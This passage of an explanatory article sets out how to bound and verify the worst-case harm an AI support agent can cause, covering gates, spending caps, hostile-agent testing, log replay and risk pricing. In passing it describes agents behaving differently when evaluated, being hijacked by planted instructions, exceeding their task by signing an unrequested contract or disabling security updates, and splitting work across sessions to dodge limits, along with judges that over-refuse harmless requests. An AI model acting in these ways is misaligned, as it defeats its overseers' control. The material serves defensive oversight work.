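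*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to look for such cases before the agents run. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. It keeps only arrows between agents whose permissions are far enough apart in the organization. To measure the distance between two resources, Parisel finds the smallest organizational unit that contains both. The distance quadruples with each level up that unit is, and increases by a factor of up to two if the resources are sensitive.

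A system passes if it meets three conditions:

1. No agent has permissions that are too far apart, counting both its own and those of every agent it can influence through a chain of arrows.
2. Someone has explicitly approved every arrow.
3. No two agents form a dangerous combination. One example is an agent that can influence the agent that approves its requests. Another is an approving agent that can influence the agent whose access it approves. A chain of arrows that brings together areas the organization wants to keep apart also counts.

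In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests access to a resource and writes to a queue of evidence. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to release the resource. Each scores 0.22, well within the individual limit of 0.5, but they fail as a pair because the requester can influence the decision. The shop's two agents would fail for the same reason. A sensible remedy would be for the approving agent to use the order record and the courier's report instead of the shop agent's notes.

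The method is a useful checklist, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Parisel applies it to an invented company and doesn't measure how many real problems it finds or how many false alarms it raises. The method covers which permissions exist, not the order or number of calls. It also gives no figure for how much harm a group of agents could do, so it can't replace a shared cap. Its distance measure treats reading a database and deleting it as the same, because both actions affect the same resource.

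A company can draw such a map only for agents it knows about, but a customer's shopping agent may also write to the shop's agent. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe. A monitor that could read everything every agent reads would make the group as easy to check as a single agent, but such a monitor is unlikely when the agents belong to different parties. The shop can't inspect the customer's agent, but it can count all its own refunds in one place, including any its agents pay because of messages from the customer's agent.

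## Checking a claim that an agent's harm is limited

Suppose the shop's owner tells an insurer that the support agent can cost the shop at most $10,000 before staff stop it. A reviewer can check this claim in six steps: confirm that every call passes through the gate, assume that the agent is hostile, compute the worst-case total for each tool, state the assumption behind each figure, test the stop and undo mechanisms, and repeat the review after any change to the model or tools. Checking the gate comes first because the totals are unreliable if some calls bypass it and go uncounted.

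### Confirm that every call passes the gate

The reviewer lists every way to issue a refund, send an email or change the website, then tries a forbidden call through each one. For refunds, the reviewer asks the agent to pay $3,000 and also sends the request directly to the payment service with each key the shop's software holds. The test fails if money moves, even if the gate's log shows a refusal. OpenAI likewise advises testers to follow a call through to the affected system.

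Comparing records can reveal routes that nobody thought of. Every refund at the payment service should match an approval in the gate's log, except refunds that staff made under their own names. Any other refund without a match means that something, such as website code with its own key, can issue refunds without going through the gate.

A gate can also check every call and still rely on an old permission decision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which Australia's cybersecurity center wrote with five agencies from allied countries, describes an imaginary company much like the shop. Its agent sorts support requests and gets broad access at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent keeps using its stored permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. To test for this, the reviewer can withdraw the agent's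 refund permission mid-session and see whether the next refund still goes through. Microsoft recommends that every service recheck the agent's role and permissions on each call.

### Assume that the agent is hostile

From here on, the reviewer treats the agent as if an attacker chose its tool calls, and discards any figure that depends on the model refusing something. Microsoft lists reliance on "the agent will only do X" among the common mistakes. Good behavior in a trial doesn't justify keeping such a figure, because agents may behave differently during evaluation, as ASD's ACSC warns.

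Assuming the worst about an agent's behavior also makes some tests simpler. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested a method that hides a risky tool until a trusted step has authorized its use. For example, `send_email` stays hidden until something confirms the recipient. They replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if the tool needed to carry it out was visible. The attack succeeded every time with all 100 tools visible, and 25% of the time when the program saw only the tools its task needed next. With the authorization rule added, it never succeeded. Seven language models then had the same 25% and 0% success rates under the last two conditions. Tiffany and colleagues made a similar assumption when they tested Sapien against a fully hijacked agent.

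The shop's own figure of about 167 visitors fails this step. The staged release limits a faulty page to that many visitors only if the fault shows in the first hour, and a hostile agent could delay the fault. As long as `deploy` accepts any code, the most harm it can do is whatever the server's credentials allow.

### Compute the worst total for each tool

The refund total is the easiest to compute. The shop caps refunds at $2,000 in any 24-hour period, and staff compare the accounts with the complaints every three days, so the agent can pay out at most $6,000 before they notice. If the cap reset at midnight instead, the agent could pay out $8,000, because 72 hours can include parts of four calendar days.

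For email, a bucket of 20 with a refill of 10 an hour lets 80 messages through in the six hours between staff checks. Staff can't defend any dollar figure for the harm from those 80 while the agent can write anything to anyone. Suppose the shop therefore limits the agent to approved templates, sent only to the customer who wrote. Staff decide that the most costly template to send wrongly is the one telling a customer the shop has canceled an order, and they estimate the lost sale and the apology at $50. The total for 80 messages is then $4,000. The blanks in a template must accept only values that the gate can check, such as an order number, because a free-text blank would again let the agent write anything.

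The website needs a tighter restriction. Suppose the agent may now change only product descriptions and pictures, not prices or code. The pipeline shows each change to 1% of visitors for an hour, then reverses it unless a staff member has approved it. The pipeline holds further changes until the hour ends.

| Tool and restriction | Time until stopped | Worst total | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
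| `refund`, $2,000 in any 24 hours | 3 days | $6,000 | No other route to the payment service; staff recognize bad refunds |
| `send_email`, any text to anyone | 6 hours | 80 emails, with no figure in dollars | Staff recognize a bad email in the sample |
| `send_email`, templates to the customer who wrote | 6 hours | $4,000 | The same, and $50 covers the worst template |
| `deploy`, any code | Unknown | Whatever the server's credentials allow | None that makes the total smaller |
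| `deploy`, descriptions and pictures only | 1 hour | 167 visitors see a bad page | Visitors arrive evenly; staff reject the page |

With the restrictions in place, the worst case is $10,000 plus the harm to 167 visitors, so the owner's claim is still false. A product description could tell those visitors that an indoor lamp is safe to use in the rain, and nobody can reliably put a dollar figure on the harm that could cause. The owner could fix the claim by having staff approve each page before any visitor sees it. The agent could then harm visitors only if staff approved a bad page.

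Adding the totals is valid only if no combination of calls does more harm than the calls do separately. The restrictions rule out the earlier example, in which an email followed a discount code for free orders, because the agent can no longer change code or write free text. OpenAI recommends testing such combinations explicitly, and Microsoft advises companies to analyze permissions together because several roles that are each reasonable can be dangerous in combination.

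### Name the assumption behind each figure

The reviewer next asks for evidence for each entry in the last column, then works out what happens if the entry is wrong. The policy may call for an accounts check every three days, but the dates of past checks are better evidence. If staff once went ten days without a check, the refund figure should be $20,000.

The email figure is more sensitive to a missed review. If the six-hourly reviewer misses the problem and staff find it only when they check the accounts three days later, the agent can send 740 emails, which total $37,000 at $50 each. The visitor figure is also too low for a busy day, because an hour can bring several times the usual traffic. The pipeline should therefore stop after 167 visitors instead of after an hour.

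A claim fails this step if nobody can trace one of its numbers to a record, a test or a named person's judgment. The $50 is a judgment, which is acceptable if it is labeled as one. Even AP2's strict financial bound holds only if a wallet keeps a correct total.

### Test the stop and the undo

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and taking away its authority are separate operations. Ending a task may leave another service with a valid credential, and revoking a credential may not stop work already under way. To test both, the reviewer can start a series of small refunds to the shop's own cards, press stop halfway through, count how many more arrive, and then try the agent's old credential directly. Each hour of delay in stopping the agent adds ten emails, or $500, to the worst case.

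The control for stopping an agent fails if it only closes the agent's window while queued calls continue, or if the only person who knows how to use it is away. Microsoft recommends practicing the whole sequence of disabling the agent's identity, replacing its credentials, and rolling back or making up for common errors. OpenAI suggests drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

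To test the undo, the reviewer has the agent damage a copy of a product page, then asks whoever is on duty to restore it. The undo fails the test if that person needs help from the hosting company, or if restoring the page erases colleagues' later edits.

### Repeat the review after a change

A new model is one reason to repeat the review. Another is that permissions can grow without anyone deciding that they should. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read-only access, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and then grants broader access than the team intended. A tool's supplier can cause the same problem with an update that lets a read-only connection write data. OpenAI advises keeping new functions switched off until their owner has reviewed them.

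The restricted shop agent is easier to review again after a change of model, because its refund and email totals don't depend on the model's skill. The reviewer can keep the arithmetic and rerun the tests of the gate and the stop. A new template or a higher cap does change the arithmetic. The claim fails this step if the last change came after the last review.

### The cost in refused work

The templates make the agent less useful. Suppose 20 of the shop's 200 daily replies don't fit any template, such as an answer about whether a lamp will fit on a particular shelf. If staff take six minutes to write each one, that is two hours of work a day. The website restriction also stops the agent from fixing a broken page, although it could draft the fix for a developer to release. If the agent only chooses among approved messages, a simple menu on the website might work almost as well. ASD's ACSC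 advises organizations to consider such alternatives, which may be less risky than an agent.

The rate limit and the refund cap also delay legitimate work. If all 200 customers write during an eight-hour day, only 100 replies can go out by the end of it, and the rest take another ten hours. Raising the refill rate to 22.5 an hour would remove the backlog, but it would also raise the six-hour total to 155 emails and the worst case from $4,000 to $7,750. If a faulty batch of lamps led to $3,000 of justified refunds in one day, the $2,000 cap would delay $1,000 of them.

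Poor design can cause refusals that add no safety. Iyer and Babu's method has a setting that controls how strongly it avoids risky tools when planning a route to the goal. With a low value, half the tasks that needed an authorized risky action failed, because the method planned a shortcut through a dangerous tool and then withheld that tool. With a higher value, the method took the longer route through the authorization step, and none of these tasks failed. No attack succeeded at either value.

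Anyone who claims that an agent's harm is limited should report how much legitimate work the limits block. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way can push people toward tools with less supervision, and the limits don't prevent harm done with those tools.

### Estimating the effect of a change from old records

Before tightening a gate, the shop might want to estimate the effect without trying it on customers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, set out when logs of the current agent can answer this. Their method replays each logged run up to the first step where the new rule would act differently from the old one. There are three possible results:

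- The rules never differ, so the logged outcome stands.
- The new gate ends the run. The harm is whatever happened before the stop, plus any later loss that the business has declared in advance.
- The run continues differently, for example because the gate refuses a call and the agent tries something else. The log can't show what happens next. The business needs similar logged cases, a new run from a saved copy of the system, or a range between the best and worst outcomes.

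The log also has to show when harm occurred. Suppose a monitor scores the risk of four steps at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a new gate stops the agent at any score above 0.94. The gate would stop this run at the third step. If the log records only that the run caused harm, nobody can tell whether the gate would have prevented it. In a test on 300 runs, researchers could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% with logs that recorded harm at each step, and at most 15.9% without that detail.

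In their main test, Zhao and colleagues used 7,200 logged runs of a coding agent to judge two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. The lenient gate refused something in 14% of runs, and the strict one in 41%. The researchers would approve a gate only if the agent broke a written policy, their definition of harm, in at most 25% of runs and completed at least 37% of its tasks.

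| Evidence | Harm with the lenient gate | Harm with the strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Log plus reruns from saved copies | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The log alone wasn't enough to decide either case. With the reruns, the researchers approved the strict gate and rejected the lenient one. A live test would have led to the same decisions, but one of suitable size would have needed about twice as many agent calls. If the researchers had taken the shortcut of treating every refusal as the end of the run, they would have wrongly approved the lenient gate.

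The method assumes that only the gate changes and that the agent doesn't know about the change in advance. When the researchers announced a gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up more often than the old logs predicted. Runs from saved copies must also behave like live ones. If 20% of runs need a rerun and imperfect copies could shift the chance of harm in those runs by 10 percentage points, the overall harm rate could be off by two points. If that rate is only one point below the ceiling, no number of reruns can certify the gate reliably.

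The method fails almost completely when the model is replaced. The original model reproduced all 99 logged runs, but a new model reproduced none, so the old log couldn't support any conclusions about the new model. The tests also covered only agents that weren't trying to evade oversight, all from one family of fairly small models. The results estimate how often a cooperative agent does harm, so they can't replace the hostile-agent step. The method may be more useful to the shop for estimating how much legitimate work a stricter gate would refuse.

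### Pricing each action against a safe default

Insurers need to price the remaining risk as well as know the worst case. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging each action a toll against a budget. The toll is the risk of taking the action minus the risk of taking a safe default instead. The default might be saving a draft instead of sending an email, or preparing a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice. The contract fixes the defaults beforehand, so the operator can't lower the toll by choosing a riskier default.

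To turn an uncertain loss X into one figure, Chen mainly uses the formula

(1/γ) × log E[exp(γX)]

where E is the average over possible outcomes and a larger γ gives more weight to bad ones. Suppose an email has a 1% chance of costing $1,000 and otherwise costs nothing. Its average loss is $10, but with γ = 0.005 the formula gives about $181. If saving a draft costs nothing, the toll is $181. This partly corrects the weakness of budgets for average harm, which charge very little for a rare disaster.

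The gate allows an action only if a cautious upper estimate of its toll fits within the remaining budget, then subtracts that estimate. With a budget of $1,000, the agent could send five such emails but not a sixth. If every estimate is high enough, the total toll of the actions that ran stays within the budget, by the same induction as for a spending cap. If there is a 99% probability that every estimate is high enough, the guarantee also holds with 99% probability.

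The guarantee limits the risk the agent takes on, not the money the shop loses. The five emails could still cost the shop $1,000 each, or $5,000 in total. So Chen describes the result as a guarantee about accounting for reserves and doesn't claim that tolls make an agent behave better. If a task has no safer alternative, the agent may refuse to do it.

Tolls can also prevent an agent from lowering its charge by splitting an action into smaller ones. If the charge depends only on the running total, ten refunds of $60 incur the same charge as one of $600. This requires that the gate update the total before the next action and that the loss depend on the total, not the order of actions. The discount code violates the second condition. An agent could also escape the charge by starting a new session or working through another agent, unless the contract counts those sessions and agents together.

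The shop could estimate tolls for refunds from past disputes, but to set them for free-form email it would need a reliable upper estimate of the harm a message could do, which it already lacked.

### Official and industry guidance in 2026

The 2026 guidance agrees most clearly on narrow permissions. In joint guidance published on May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), ASD's ACSC and other agencies advise organizations never to give agents broad access and to use them only for low-risk tasks that aren't sensitive. Read literally, this would rule out a support agent that handles customers' addresses and refunds. Microsoft accepts riskier work if the agent has a narrow role for each task, extra access expires when the task ends, and high-impact actions such as deletions need further approval.

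OpenAI's advice on limiting the size of harm goes further than Microsoft's. It recommends that payment systems enforce thresholds themselves and that agents have enforceable limits on repeated actions and delegation. Microsoft's advice covers which data and operations an agent can reach but doesn't mention spending caps or rate limits. Neither company explains how to calculate a total like the shop's $10,000 from its controls.

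OpenAI and Microsoft both expect some actions to go wrong. OpenAI asks for a way to recover from each important type of action, and Microsoft recommends rehearsing recovery. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority instead asks for a person's approval before an action that is irreversible or high-stakes. Approval beforehand helps with emails and data leaks, which a recovery plan can't undo.

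Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on August 20 after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorized. The advice recommends isolated environments, human oversight and tightly controlled access, with formal guidance to follow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) adds that organizations should be able to shut agents down immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported that the agency had earlier told organizations to "start small" and plan for failure. For the shop, starting small could mean capping refunds at $200 a day for the first month, which would limit the three-day loss to $600 while staff find out how long detection actually takes.

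### Whether limits on calls are enough

*Before the Tool Call* treats the whole problem as one of authorization. Madden similarly blames the well-known deletions on dangerous tools rather than agents. The best argument for this position is that a hard limit works whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or hostile, and still works if the model changes. Iyer and Babu's results support it for tools the agent doesn't yet have authority to use.

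Iyer and Babu also say that this protection doesn't prevent misuse after a legitimate authorization or harmful values in a permitted call, and that it fails completely if an attacker's text can forge the authorization. For many businesses, though, a known maximum of $6,000 in bad refunds is a tolerable risk, like giving an employee a company card. Narrow permissions with hard limits seem to be enough for ordinary tasks where each tool has a total that the business could afford to lose.

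OpenAI argues that the gate must also check whether a call fits the task. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, so a spending cap would allow the renewal, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

It can be hard to decide whether an action fits an agent's purpose. A rule that sends every new contract to a person is easy to enforce, but a refund for an undamaged lamp fits the support agent's purpose if the customer lies about the damage. A model that judges purpose can also be wrong, and Ray's tests showed how many harmless requests a cautious judge may block. OpenAI recommends using such models to raise doubts, but never as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. The shop could safely let a judge refuse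 calls that the caps would allow, but it shouldn't let the judge raise a cap.

Other work focuses on the agent itself. Nayebi tries to build acceptance of correction and shutdown into an agent's objectives, and Kutasov and colleagues trained models to turn down opportunities to cause harm. ASD's ACSC and its partners call for better evaluations designed for agents. To show why permissions may not be enough, they describe an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. Each step could be permitted, and a counter would show nothing unusual. The same is true of a false email that leads a warehouse to scrap good stock. When an agent must write freely, its own judgment may be the main safeguard against ruinous messages.

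The main objection is that nobody can yet verify that judgment well enough, since good behavior in a test is weak evidence about new situations. Evidence about the model is still useful if it gives the shop reason to think a bad email is less likely. But if the shop wants its agent to write freely, that evidence won't supply the dollar figure missing from the table.
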